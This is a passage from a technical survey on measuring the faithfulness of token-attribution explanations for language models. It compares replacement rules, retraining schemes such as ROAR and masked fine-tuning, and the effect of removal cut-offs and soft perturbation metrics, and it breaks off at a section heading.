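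Replacing a removed token with a stand-in keeps the input's length and the other tokens' positions unchanged, and *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* notes that many implementations use one for this reason. But a neutral stand-in is hard to find. GPT-2 has no separate unknown token, because it can spell any word from smaller pieces. Edin and colleagues used its end-of-text token instead of a mask. That token separated documents in GPT-2's training data, so in the middle of a sentence it may signal that the earlier words belong to a different text.

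Recent studies have tried other replacements. *DMDIntel* (2026) masks the top-ranked tokens with whitespace characters. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which explains a model that takes images and text, replaces words in the question with the padding token and blurs the selected parts of the image. Padding normally makes the texts in a batch equal in length, and software usually hides it from the model. If it isn't hidden, the model processes a vector that training may have barely changed.

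Zeroing an embedding removes the word's content but leaves its position in the sequence. In Llama's first layer, a zero vector gets a raw attention score of 0, which the model converts to a positive weight. The zeroed position can therefore receive more attention than a real word with a negative score.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, introduced blocked attention as a replacement rule. They set the attention to the removed token to zero at every position and rescale the other weights to sum to 1. For example, if one position attends to "brilliant", "quietly" and "film" with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, blocking "brilliant" changes the other two weights to 0.6 and 0.4. Zeroing the content of "brilliant" while keeping the original weights would instead combine the other two words in the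 same proportions but at half the strength.

A researcher who zeroes embeddings must also decide whether the model should recompute its attention. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) defines both versions for decoder-only models such as Llama and Mistral. If the model recomputes its attention, the output changes both because content is lost and because attention shifts to other words. Fixing the attention weights at their values for the original text mostly isolates the effect of the lost content, but the model would never process the altered text that way on its own.

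Huang and Chan's metrics belong to a family called soft perturbation, which zeroes embeddings at random with probabilities set by the importance scores. Whether this produces less unnatural inputs than removing whole tokens, as supporters argue, depends on how much of an embedding is zeroed at once. *ReAGent* (Zhao and Shan, 2024) zeroes individual numbers within each embedding, so a token can survive in part. Huang and Chan's formula uses one random draw per embedding to decide whether to keep or zero all of it, so each altered text contains some completely empty positions, as it would under ordinary zeroing.

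### Replacing words with other words

Replacing removed tokens with ordinary words avoids special tokens, but those words add information of their own. Basu and Chakraborty fill the gaps with words from other texts in the same dataset. They exclude words that strongly indicate a label, but acknowledge that some of the remaining words may still be associated with one. In their example, a model is 0.78 confident that "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" is positive, and the explanation consists of "gorgeous" and "seductive". When everything else is deleted, confidence falls to 0.72, so sufficiency is 0.06. When filler words are put in the gaps instead, confidence falls to 0.61 and sufficiency is 0.17, a worse score for the same explanation.

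A second language model can choose replacement words that fit the sentence. Zhao and Shan's attribution method uses RoBERTa in this way to explain GPT and OPT models. They evaluate the method by zeroing embeddings, so it does not benefit from sharing a replacement rule with the metric. If any method in their comparison has that advantage, it is integrated gradients, which uses all-zero embeddings as its reference input.

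Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, use a second model, the editor, to rewrite the text. They mask the 10 percent of tokens that the attribution method ranks highest, then give the editor the masked text and the label that the original model ranked second. The editor writes a complete text intended to produce that label. If the prediction does not change, they mask another 10 percent and try again, up to 50 percent. An attribution method counts as more faithful if the editor needs fewer masked tokens to change the prediction. The editors were decoder-only models, so the researchers had to add a mask token to the vocabulary and train the editors to fill it in.

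Rewriting a highlighted word tests something different from deleting it. Changing "brilliant" to "dull" removes evidence for the positive label and adds evidence for the negative one. The result shows whether rewriting the highlighted words is enough to change the prediction, not how much the model's confidence depended on them. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh also warn that the editor that rewrites the words may change the label by exploiting a shortcut in the original model.

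### Lost information or an unfamiliar input

A classifier trained on complete reviews may become less confident when a word is masked or deleted partly because the input is unfamiliar. Suppose its confidence in "positive" falls from 0.90 to 0.60 when a mask token replaces "brilliant". An explanation that picked "brilliant" gets a comprehensiveness score of 0.30, the whole drop. If losing the word caused only 0.10 of that drop, the score is three times as high as it should be.

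Hase and colleagues credit the clearest earlier version of this objection to Sara Hooker and co-authors, who argued that we can't tell whether performance falls because information was lost or because the input no longer resembles the training data. Hase and colleagues reply that this distinction doesn't apply to a fixed, trained model, because replacing the word caused the whole drop in its prediction. A different model, trained on masked reviews, might have stayed at 0.80.

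Hase and colleagues still think unfamiliar inputs are a problem, for another reason. People expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned to treat as evidence. But training teaches a model little about how to respond to inputs unlike any it has seen, so its response depends more on the initial weights, the random seed and the training settings. An explanation or metric that uses such inputs then depends on these things too. Hase and colleagues call the result socially misaligned, meaning that the explanation conveys a different kind of information than people expect.

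Their example is a BERT model trained on a sentiment dictionary to label single words as positive or negative. To measure a word's importance, a researcher replaces it with the mask token and records the drop in confidence. Since each input is only one word, every test compares the original prediction with the model's prediction for a lone mask token. The dictionary has no entry for the mask token, so the model was never trained on what to predict for it.

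In a hypothetical example of this effect, two classifiers differ only in their random seed and give identical predictions for real words.

| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "positive" for "brilliant" | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Probability of "positive" for "dreadful" | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Probability of "positive" for the mask token | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Importance of "brilliant" to its label | 0.45 | 0.05 |
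| Importance of "dreadful" to its label | 0.45 | 0.85 |

The two classifiers learned the same thing about "brilliant" and "dreadful", but masking the words gives different results. With the first seed, the two words appear equally important. With the second, "brilliant" seems to matter little and "dreadful" a great deal, because the classifier happens to treat a mask token as positive.

The example is extreme. In a full review, the remaining words still guide the prediction, so the model's response to a mask token should matter less. BERT was also pretrained with the mask token, although that training gave no signal about whether a mask should count as positive or negative. The argument shows that the seed can affect a faithfulness score, but not how large the effect is on ordinary texts.

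The ranking of attribution methods may still be correct. If unfamiliarity lowers the model's confidence by 0.20 whichever token the researcher masks, every method's score rises by the same 0.20 and the order stays the same. The order could be wrong if unfamiliarity lowers confidence more for the tokens some methods select than for those other methods select.

### Which rules disturbed encoders least

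Hase and colleagues compared five rules by how much they reduced a classifier's accuracy. They trained BERT and RoBERTa, each with ten random seeds, on SST-2, which contains sentences from film reviews, and SNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. They then removed a random 20, 50 or 80 percent of the tokens. Because every rule removed the same tokens, they attributed any difference in accuracy to how unfamiliar each rule made the input.

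Blocked attention and the mask token did best. The better of the two beat the third-best rule by up to 1.6 points of accuracy on SNLI and 2.4 on SST-2 for BERT, and by up to 5.5 points on SNLI and 4.7 on SST-2 for RoBERTa. On SST-2, zero embeddings were up to 10.5 points worse than the mask token for BERT, and deletion was up to 4.7 points worse than blocked attention for RoBERTa. Hase and colleagues therefore recommend blocked attention or the mask token for ordinary classifiers. The choice matters much less if the classifier has also trained on texts with missing tokens.

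The fifth rule uses a language model to fill the gaps in several ways and combines the classifier's predictions for the completed texts. Its accuracy was often more than 10 points below that of the best rule, which is surprising because it was designed to give the classifier realistic text. It was also more than ten times slower than the other rules. Its accuracy may have suffered because the text was misleading rather than unfamiliar. When most of a review is missing, the language model has to make up much of it, and the added words may point to the wrong label.

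Given that possibility, accuracy is a fair test of unfamiliarity only if all the replacement rules leave the model with equal information. A rule that adds words or helps the model guess the removed ones breaks this condition. The experiment also removed random tokens, whereas a faithfulness metric removes the ones that an attribution method ranks highest. The results come from two encoders that were already small by the standards of 2021, so they are weak evidence about current decoder-only models.

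### The dispute over the mask and unknown tokens

Mylonas and colleagues recommend the unknown token for encoders and argue against the mask token. BERT learned to fill masks with words that fit the context. If "brilliant" is masked in "A quietly brilliant film", the context still suggests a compliment, so the model may represent the gap much as it would represent "moving" or "brilliant". Its confidence would then stay high, and an explanation that correctly picked "brilliant" would get too low a score.

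The argument could be right, but Mylonas and colleagues did not test it directly. Their example with "metric" and "amazing" compares the unknown token with deletion, not with the mask token, and covers only the attention weights for one sentence. They also found that their faithfulness metric, which uses the unknown token, agreed with human markings more closely than a simpler metric did. But the two metrics have different formulas, so the token may not explain the difference, and agreement with human markings measures plausibility, not faithfulness.

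Hase and colleagues did not test the unknown token, and their results fit two explanations. Accuracy may have stayed high under masking because masked texts are relatively similar to BERT's training data, or because BERT recovered some of the missing words. Blocking attention to the removed tokens was also one of the two best rules, and it gives the model no mask token to fill, which is slight evidence for the first explanation.

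The unknown token seldom appears in ordinary English text because BERT's tokeniser breaks most rare words into familiar pieces. A model may therefore respond to the token's rarity as well as to the missing word.

A direct test would compare words that are easy to guess from context with words that are hard to guess. If Mylonas and colleagues are right, masking should produce smaller drops than the unknown token does, mainly for the easy words. This would affect rankings as well as scores, because masking would penalise attribution methods that tend to select guessable words.

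### Tests on decoder-only models

The argument about guessing applies to models trained to fill in masks, and most decoder-only models were not. Basu and Chakraborty report that masking produces degenerate outputs in decoder-only models, so for these models they only delete tokens or replace them with words from other examples. Lan and colleagues chose blocked attention for Llama 3.1-8B.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh measured how often several replacement rules produced out-of-distribution input for Gemma-2b, a decoder-only model with about two billion parameters. They counted an altered text as out-of-distribution if the model assigned it a lower probability than 99 percent of the original sentences. They altered 200 sentences from SST-2, replacing between 10 and 50 percent of the tokens in each, and averaged the results. The table gives the percentage of altered texts that were out-of-distribution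 for the instruction-tuned version of Gemma, which had no extra training on film reviews. Each column is for a different attribution method used to choose the tokens. The first uses the size of the gradient, erasure zeroes one token at a time, and KernelSHAP is a Shapley method.

| Replacement rule | Gradient norm (%) | Erasure (%) | KernelSHAP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting by an editor (range over three editors) | 1.4–8.3 | 1.3–10.9 | 1.7–6.4 |
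| Deletion | 19.9 | 32.8 | 81.4 |
| Blocked attention | 80.9 | 62.6 | 74.1 |
| Mask token | 94.8 | 93.3 | 98.5 |
| Unknown token | 97.5 | 97.3 | 99.8 |

The mask token, one of the two best rules for encoders in 2021, was among the worst here, and deletion beat blocked attention for two of the three attribution methods. The two experiments measured different things, so their results don't directly contradict each other. A classifier can label an improbable text correctly, and a mask token is itself an improbable word, so a text that contains several may count as out-of-distribution even if they hardly affect the predicted label. Still, the results give little reason to assume that a rule chosen for BERT will suit a decoder-only model.

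After the researchers fine-tuned Gemma on the review data, no rule put more than 2.3 percent of texts over the threshold. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh conclude that fine-tuning makes a model more resilient to altered inputs, but they also cite research showing that it makes models worse at detecting unusual text. The low figures may therefore mean that the test had stopped working, not that the altered texts had become familiar to the model.

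The editors, which are trained to write complete sentences, produced by far the most natural texts. This makes rewriting attractive for instruction-tuned models when the researcher wants to know what would change the prediction. A researcher who wants to measure the effect of losing a word, without adding evidence for another label, still has to choose among rules that produce less natural text.

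The share of out-of-distribution texts also varies by attribution method. Deletion made about 20 percent of the texts out-of-distribution when the gradient method chose the tokens, but 81 percent when KernelSHAP did. A method could therefore gain comprehensiveness simply because removing its tokens leaves text less familiar to the model. For the instruction-tuned model, the rules other than rewriting also agreed poorly on which attribution methods were most faithful.

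## Adapting the model to inputs with missing tokens

Researchers can avoid unfamiliar inputs without changing the model by filling the gaps with natural text. Alternatively, they can train the model on texts with missing tokens so that it learns how to respond to them. Training procedures differ in how much computation they require and in which model the resulting score applies to.

### Retraining after each removal

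The best-known procedure is ROAR (remove and retrain), which Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, introduced for image classifiers. For each attribution method, the researcher takes four steps:

1. Score the pixels of every training and test image, using the original model.
2. Replace the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of pixels with an average colour.
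3. Train a new model on the altered training images, starting from random weights.
4. Measure the new model's accuracy on the altered test images.

The attribution method that ranks first is the one whose selected pixels, when altered, cause the steepest fall in accuracy. The altered test images are familiar to the new model because it was trained on similar ones.

When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels in ImageNet's labelled photographs, the original model's accuracy fell from 76.7 to 0.5 percent. A model retrained on such images reached 63.5 percent. The altered images still contained most of the information needed for the task, but the original model couldn't use it.

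Retraining also changed which attribution methods appeared to work. Without retraining, simple gradients, integrated gradients and a third gradient method all appeared to find important pixels. After retraining, removing the pixels they ranked highest reduced accuracy less than removing random ones, on all three datasets and at every level of removal. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine gradients from many noisy copies of an image, did far better than random.

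This evidence took a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 variants of the methods, both removing and keeping the top pixels, which required 540 altered datasets. They trained five models on each, for a total of 2,700 training runs.

Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, adapted ROAR to text as Recursive ROAR, which masks the top tokens in steps and recomputes the importance scores at each step. Recomputing the scores addresses one kind of redundancy. If a review calls a film both "brilliant" and "moving", masking "brilliant" may not lower accuracy, because the retrained model can use "moving". Scores computed once, on the full text, might rank "moving" low, but scores recomputed after "brilliant" is masked should rank it high.

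Tests of four attribution methods on eight datasets, using RoBERTa and an older type of network with attention, showed that each method's apparent faithfulness depended on both the model and the task. Recomputing the scores requires more computation, because the researcher has to generate explanations for the whole training set again at each step.

### What retraining can hide

A retrained model may do the task in a new way. Hooker and colleagues tested ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label, and gave it the worst possible ranking, with the 12 uninformative features on top. Removing those features without retraining quickly lowered accuracy, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining accuracy held until informative features were removed. Hooker and colleagues take this as evidence that retraining is necessary.

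However, all 16 features in their data share a common source of noise. A fitted linear model uses the uninformative features to subtract that noise from the informative ones, so the original model did depend on them. A version with three features makes this easier to see:

- Feature 1 is the signal plus some noise.
- Feature 2 is the signal plus twice the same noise.
- Feature 3 is the noise alone.

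Suppose the original model recovers the signal by subtracting feature 3 from feature 1. A model retrained without feature 3 can double feature 1 and subtract feature 2, which also gives the signal exactly. ROAR would therefore rate feature 3 as unimportant, although the original model could not work without it.

The pattern of removals can also reveal the label, a problem that *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) credits Rong and co-authors with identifying. Suppose every positive review reads "The acting is brilliant but the plot is thin" and every negative one reads "The acting is decent but the plot is dreadful". A good attribution method picks "brilliant" in the first and "dreadful" in the second, so masking leaves a gap in the first clause of every positive review and the second clause of every negative one. The retrained model can infer the label from the gap's position,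 so its accuracy stays perfect and a correct explanation appears worthless.

Both problems make explanations look less faithful than they are. They can also change how the methods rank, because some methods' choices reveal the label more clearly than others'.

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports another distortion on images, where both ROAR and ROAD, a later metric designed to reduce leakage, favour blurry attributions. One plausible reason is that a retrained model can infer a single missing pixel from its neighbours more easily than a whole missing region. Hooker and colleagues noticed that their two winning methods tended to remove whole objects while the others removed scattered pixels, so this bias may have helped them win. On text, ROAR might similarly favour methods that select whole phrases.

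### Training once on randomly masked texts

Random masks do not depend on the label, so training on them does not teach a model to infer the label from the positions of the missing tokens. The same trained model can also be used to evaluate every attribution method in the comparison.

Hase and colleagues call their version counterfactual training. They double each training batch by adding a copy of every text. Each copy keeps the label but only a random 5, 10, 20 or 50 percent of the tokens. Test accuracy fell by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets.

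Copies that keep only uninformative words appear with every label, so the model learns to make less confident predictions for them. If the two classifiers in the earlier random-seed example had trained on lone mask tokens, half labelled positive and half negative, both would have moved towards a 0.50 probability of positive for the mask. The importance of "brilliant" would then depend much less on the seed.

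Hase and colleagues report drastic differences in the explanation metrics after this training. When they compared attribution methods, only their own search method consistently beat a random search for good explanations. It outscored the second-best method by up to 17 points on comprehensiveness. But it searches for the set of tokens that scores best on the metric, so its win partly reflects the design of the test.

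The training copies also suit sufficiency better than comprehensiveness. They keep at most half of the tokens, as the inputs for sufficiency do, while the inputs for comprehensiveness keep at least half. A text that has lost only 5 percent of its tokens is more like a complete text than like the training copies.

*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2024) describes masked fine-tuning, which leaves half of each training batch unmasked. For each text in the other half, it draws a masking rate anywhere from 0 to 100 percent and masks that share of the tokens at random. On 16 classification datasets, RoBERTa lost no accuracy on unmasked texts. Training took roughly twice as many passes through the data, and some runs of the larger RoBERTa model failed to converge on two artificial question-answering datasets.

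They checked in two ways whether masked texts had become familiar to the adapted models. The first check used fully masked texts, in which the only information left is the length. A model that handles masks properly should do at least as well on these as one that always guesses the most common label. Ordinary classifiers did worse than this baseline, while the adapted ones effectively matched it. The second check was a statistical test that compares the model's internal representations of a masked test text with those of randomly masked validation texts. Across the datasets, only the adapted models passed consistently when an attribution method chose which tokens to mask. This test matters because attribution methods do not choose tokens at random, but passing it cannot prove that an input is familiar.

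To score an attribution method, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar mask the tokens it ranks as most important in steps, recompute the importance scores each time and plot the model's performance. The score is the area between this curve and the curve for random masking, as a percentage of the area for an explanation that immediately lowers performance to the fully masked level. The table compares these scores with published scores from Recursive ROAR on the film-review sentences of SST-2 and on bAbI-2, which asks questions about short artificial stories. Higher scores are better.

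| Method | SST-2, masked fine-tuning | SST-2, Recursive ROAR | bAbI-2, masked fine-tuning | bAbI-2, Recursive ROAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 45.3 | 32.9 | 98.3 | 42.0 |
| Gradient | 40.4 | 26.1 | 96.3 | 57.8 |
| Gradient times input | 23.5 | 18.6 | 92.0 | 48.1 |

Recursive ROAR and masked fine-tuning rank the three methods in the same order on SST-2. On bAbI-2, integrated gradients ranks last under Recursive ROAR and first under masked fine-tuning. However, the 95 percent confidence intervals under masked fine-tuning overlap, so its scores don't separate the methods on that dataset. Under Recursive ROAR, the gradient method beats integrated gradients by a margin well outside the intervals. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar warn that the comparison is imperfect, because the models differ and Recursive ROAR leaks the label.

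A smaller choice, whether to keep the sign that shows if a token counts for or against the label, affected the scores even more. The table uses versions of the methods that ignore the sign. Keeping it raised the score of integrated gradients on SST-2 from 45.3 to 105.6. With signs, the researcher can mask the words that support the label first and leave those that oppose it, which can flip the model's prediction and raise the score above 100. For gradient times input, keeping the sign lowered the score to −12.2, worse than random masking.

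The two methods that scored highest on SST-2 both use masking. Word omission scored 171.3, and a search that directly optimises the faithfulness metric scored 187.3. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar argue that masked fine-tuning makes such explanations more faithful because the methods no longer rely on unfamiliar inputs. They could not test this against an ordinary classifier because they consider the metric invalid there. The comparison also favours methods that replace tokens in the same way as the metric.

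### Fine-tuning a copy for the test

In F-Fidelity, Zheng and colleagues leave the deployed model unchanged and fine-tune a copy on inputs with up to 10 percent of their elements masked at random. They then run the test on the copy. To keep the test inputs similar to the training inputs, they remove a random half of the explanation's tokens, but never more than 10 percent of the whole text. They average the results over 50 random draws. In a 40-token review with an 8-token explanation, each draw removes 4 of the 8 tokens. If the explanation has 20 tokens, each draw still removes only 4 because of the 10 percent cap. They compute a second score by applying the same procedure to the tokens outside the explanation.

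With the cap, the second score is measured with at least 90 percent of the text still present, whereas ordinary sufficiency keeps only the explanation. A good score therefore shows that the model can do without a few low-ranked tokens at a time, which is a much weaker result than showing that the explanation is enough on its own.

F-Fidelity needs one round of fine-tuning to evaluate all the attribution methods. For two methods on an image dataset, it took 4,026 seconds in total, while ROAR took 7,378, and the gap grows with each method added.

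Zheng and colleagues tested whether each metric could recover a known order. They added increasing amounts of noise to one explanation, producing six versions from best to worst. On one image dataset, using explanations from a method called Grad-CAM, they measured how well the scores for removing important pixels matched the correct order. With the sign set so that 1 means a perfect match, the rank correlation was 0.60 for F-Fidelity, −0.81 for plain removal and −0.99 for ROAR, which almost exactly reversed the correct order.

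On text, plain removal needed little help. For a small transformer on SST-2, the average correlation across levels of removal was 0.93 for plain removal and 1.00 for F-Fidelity. For an older recurrent network, it was 1.00 for plain removal and 0.99 for F-Fidelity. Zheng and colleagues attribute the difference between images and text to how well the original models tolerate masking:

| Model and data | Accuracy, no masking (%) | Original, 10% masked (%) | Fine-tuned copy, 10% masked (%) |
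|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, CIFAR-100 | 73.2 | 41.8 | 73.0 |
| Small transformer, SST-2 | 80.9 | 73.3 | 78.9 |
| Recurrent network, SST-2 | 82.5 | 79.8 | 79.2 |

They suggest masking a few random tokens before choosing a metric, and using plain removal if the model's accuracy hardly falls. This check takes little enough compute to run before any comparison. But their test on text was easy, because the six explanations came from one attribution method and differed by large steps in the amount of noise.

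### Which model the score describes

The main objection to all these procedures is that they score explanations on an adapted model, while people want to know about the deployed one. Similar accuracy doesn't resolve this, because Hsia and colleagues showed that two models can make identical predictions on ordinary texts and still get very different comprehensiveness scores. Masked training could also change which words a model uses. For example, if "brilliant" is often masked in reviews that also contain "moving", a classifier may learn to rely more on "moving" than it would if trained on the full reviews.

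This objection may become more serious the more a researcher adapts the model. In experiments on images, Zheng and colleagues found that fine-tuning with more masking made the copy more accurate on incomplete inputs, but also made its predictions agree less with the original model's. They recommend moderate masking as a compromise.

Hooker and colleagues accept that ROAR tests a different model but argue that the results are still informative. If accuracy falls after retraining, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model as well. If it does not fall, either the original model did not need those inputs or other inputs contain the same information. In the three-feature example, other inputs do contain the same information, so ROAR underrates a feature that the original model used. ROAR is therefore better suited to finding inputs that carry information the other inputs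 lack than to finding what a particular model relied on.

Hase and colleagues and Madsen, Reddy and Chandar give a stronger answer by adapting the model once and deploying that same model. The explanations, the faithfulness scores and the real decisions then all come from one set of weights. A lender could do this with a new credit model, though training would take somewhat longer and the model might lose a little accuracy. It would not help with loans already refused using an older, unadapted model. The resulting ranking of attribution methods applies to the adapted model and may not hold for an ordinary classifier trained on the same data.

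F-Fidelity has to use the adapted copy as a proxy for the original model. The attribution method explains the original, and the metric measures how the copy responds. In a reassuring but informal comparison, Zheng and colleagues found that Grad-CAM highlighted similar image regions for the two models. For text, a researcher could apply each attribution method to both models and check whether its top tokens stay the same.

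### Whether adapted models give consistent rankings

Making inputs with missing tokens more familiar to the model should make rankings of attribution methods depend less on the replacement rule, but none of the results above establishes that it does. Hase and colleagues come closest, because they compared several rules and found that the choice affected accuracy much less in models with counterfactual training. But a classifier can be equally accurate with masked and deleted tokens even when attribution methods rank differently under the two rules.

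Each of the other experiments used a single replacement rule on text. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar used the mask token, and Zheng and colleagues replaced tokens with zeros. Their results show that the adapted models cope better with the replacement used in each experiment. ROAR clearly affects rankings, but Hooker and colleagues demonstrated only that testing with and without retraining gives different results.

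Adaptation may not by itself make the rankings agree across removal rules. A model adapted only to mask tokens has not been trained on zero vectors or shortened texts, so those inputs may be as unfamiliar as before. To test whether adaptation helps, researchers could fine-tune one model on a mixture of rules, rank the attribution methods under each rule, and compute Kendall's tau between the rankings. If tau were higher than for the same model without the extra training, adaptation would have made the rankings more robust.

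### Large instruction-tuned models

ROAR is impractical for large models. Even with fine-tuning instead of training from scratch, comparing four attribution methods at five levels of removal with five random seeds would take 100 runs for one dataset.

A single round of fine-tuning on masked prompts is feasible for anyone who can train the model. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar leave this to future work for decoder-only models and expect it to be harder than for RoBERTa, which was pretrained with a mask token. They suggest masking random input tokens while continuing to train the model to predict text, and cite earlier work by Vafa and co-authors that applied a similar idea to decoder-only models. They also mention telling an instruction-tuned model in the prompt that some content may be redacted, which requires no training and so could work through a commercial interface. However, even if the model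 interprets the instruction correctly, it might not respond to the gaps as it would to a real loss of information.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model from Guide Labs that is trained with masking from the start. It is a diffusion language model, which learns by restoring randomly masked tokens. The developers say this teaches the model what a position with no information looks like, so masking a token for an attribution no longer creates an unfamiliar input. They report benchmark results within about 10 percent of the average for open models of similar size that used roughly 2 to 16 times as much computation.

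Steerling-8B shows that a model of this size can be trained on masked inputs without performing much worse than comparable models. The claim that masked inputs are familiar to the model follows from how it was trained, but this does not by itself show that rankings of attribution methods would be stable. Mylonas and colleagues' objection that a model may infer a masked word from its context also applies when the model is trained to restore missing words.

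## Choosing how many tokens to remove

Besides a metric, a replacement rule and a model, a researcher has to choose how many of the top-ranked tokens to remove. This cut-off is usually a percentage of the text. Changing it can reverse the ranking of two attribution methods, because one may be better at finding the single most influential token and the other at finding a group of tokens that matter together.

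### How the cut-off changes the order

Suppose a classifier is 0.95 confident that "The brilliant cast makes this funny and moving film work" is positive, and each of the ten words is one token. Method A's five highest-ranked tokens are, in order, "brilliant", "cast", "film", "makes" and "work". Method B's are "moving", "funny", "brilliant", "film" and "cast". The drops in confidence below are invented.

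| Top tokens removed | Share of the text | Drop for A | Drop for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 20% | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 30% | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.45 |

Deleting "brilliant" lowers confidence more than any other single deletion, so A wins at 10 percent. But A then leaves "funny" and "moving" in place, which keeps the model's confidence fairly high. B has removed all three adjectives by the third step, which lowers confidence to 0.50, and it wins by 0.20 at 50 percent.

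Either result could be relevant. A developer looking for the one word a classifier depends on most would prefer A, while someone who needs all the main reasons for a decision would prefer B.

### What an average over cut-offs hides

Averaging over several cut-offs, as AOPC does, gives a single winner but hides the reversal. The winner can also depend on how the software rounds. ERASER uses cut-offs of 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50%, and in a ten-token text the first two come to less than one token. If the software rounds up, it removes one token at each of the first three cut-offs, and A wins by 0.21 to 0.18. If it rounds down, it removes nothing at the first two, and B wins by 0.14 to 0.13.

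Averaging over all ten removal steps favours B more clearly. If A's last five drops are 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.45, and B's stay at 0.45, the averages are 0.27 for A and 0.39 for B. Publishing the score at each cut-off would let readers see where the methods' ranking changes.

In long texts, most removal steps may not distinguish the methods. Suppose one phrase carries all the evidence, and confidence falls by 0.45 once the whole phrase is gone. One method finishes removing the phrase after 6 tokens and another after 30, so the first is ahead at 24 steps and the two are tied at the rest. Averaged over every step, the first method's lead is 0.45 × 24/30 = 0.36 in a 30-token text, but only 0.45 × 24/300 = 0.036 in a 300-token text. Using the ERASER percentages shrinks the lead less. In the 300-token text, they correspond to removing 3, 15, 30, 60 and 150 tokens, and the methods differ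 only at 15, so the average lead is 0.45/5 = 0.09.

In *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, Zhao and Aletras (2023) found that comprehensiveness changed little as they removed more of the text from biomedical abstracts averaging 363 tokens. They suggest that the top 2 percent of tokens, about six in 300, may already include every word relevant to the task.

### Measured effects of the cut-off

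Basu and Chakraborty credit Jonathan Kamp and co-authors with showing in 2023 that conclusions about explanations depend on how many top tokens the researcher selects. Basu and Chakraborty also test the cut-off directly, applying attention and gradient attribution to German and French sentiment data. They use GPT-2 and LFM2, which has 2.6 billion parameters.

For each text, the test keeps the explanation's top tokens, deletes or replaces the rest, and records how much of the model's original confidence remains. It then does the same with 50 random token sets of the same size. The win rate is the percentage of random sets that preserve less confidence than the explanation's tokens, so 50 percent is chance level. The table gives attention's win rate minus gradient's, in percentage points.

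| Model and language | 10% kept | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, German | −7.3 | +6.5 | +7.3 | +14.6 | +24.6 |
| LFM2, German | −8.7 | +5.3 | −5.0 | −2.8 | −0.7 |
| GPT-2, French | −0.6 | −0.6 | −1.6 | −1.6 | −2.5 |
| LFM2, French | +16.4 | −2.9 | −5.6 | +1.8 | +1.0 |

The ranking of gradient and attention changes with the cut-off in three of the four rows. The clearest case is GPT-2 on German, where gradient leads by 7 points when 10 percent of tokens are removed and trails by 25 points at 50 percent. The published sweep has no confidence intervals, so some of the smaller reversals may be noise. Basu and Chakraborty use 20 percent in their main experiments as a middle ground, but for LFM2 on German it is the only cut-off at which attention leads.

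The third row is the only one without a reversal, but it is also the least reliable because its figures don't match others in the paper. In the sweep, attention has a win rate of 49.0 percent for GPT-2 on French at the 20 percent cut-off. Elsewhere in the paper, the win rate for the same model, language and cut-off is 15.8 percent with deletion and 23.9 percent with filler words.

Zhao and Aletras looked for the best cut-off by measuring diagnosticity, which here is how often a metric scores a real explanation above random importance scores. On short texts, diagnosticity rose and then fell as the cut-off increased. They attribute the fall to random selections becoming large enough to include the useful words. On a reading-comprehension dataset, moving the cut-off from 20 to 30 percent raised the faithfulness scores but lowered diagnosticity, so choosing the cut-off with the highest faithfulness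 scores would have produced a less reliable test. Zhao and Aletras conclude that it is hard to define an optimal cut-off, and propose metrics that don't require one.

### Soft perturbation

Their alternative is soft perturbation, which sets some of the numbers in every token's embedding to zero at random:

x′ = e × x, where each entry of e is 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise

Here x is the original embedding, x′ is the altered one, and the multiplication is entry by entry. For a token with importance score a, between 0 and 1, q equals a when the researcher wants to keep important tokens and 1 − a when the goal is to remove them. If "brilliant" has a score of 0.9 and an embedding of 1,000 numbers, the method keeps about 900 of them when q = a and about 100 when q = 1 − a.

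Let d be the drop in the model's confidence after the perturbation, counted as zero if confidence rises, and let d₀ be the drop when every embedding is zero. After simplification, the two metrics are

soft comprehensiveness = d / d₀, with important tokens mostly removed

soft sufficiency = 1 − d / d₀, with important tokens mostly kept

Higher values are better for both metrics, unlike ordinary sufficiency, where lower is better. Both use the size of each word's score, so they can distinguish two explanations that select the same top words but weight them differently.

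Zhao and Aletras tested the metrics with five attribution methods and four classification datasets, using BERT and two similar encoders. The soft versions had higher diagnosticity on average, at 0.529 against 0.394 for comprehensiveness and 0.462 against 0.349 for sufficiency. Soft comprehensiveness raised diagnosticity from 0.315 to 0.628 on the biomedical abstracts, but did slightly worse than the ordinary version on the reading-comprehension data. Soft sufficiency did worse than ordinary sufficiency on news articles, at 0.294 against 0.385.

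Changing the metric also changed which attribution methods ranked highest. Zhao and Aletras compare methods by how often each one beats random scores. Under ordinary comprehensiveness, integrated gradients came first and DeepLIFT, which compares the network's internal activity with its activity on a reference input, came fourth. Under soft comprehensiveness, DeepLIFT came first and integrated gradients fourth. Kendall's tau between the two rankings of the five methods is −0.6, but four of the five soft values lie between 0.514 and 0.526, so the differences between those four methods are small.

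### Why the diagnosticity values are so low

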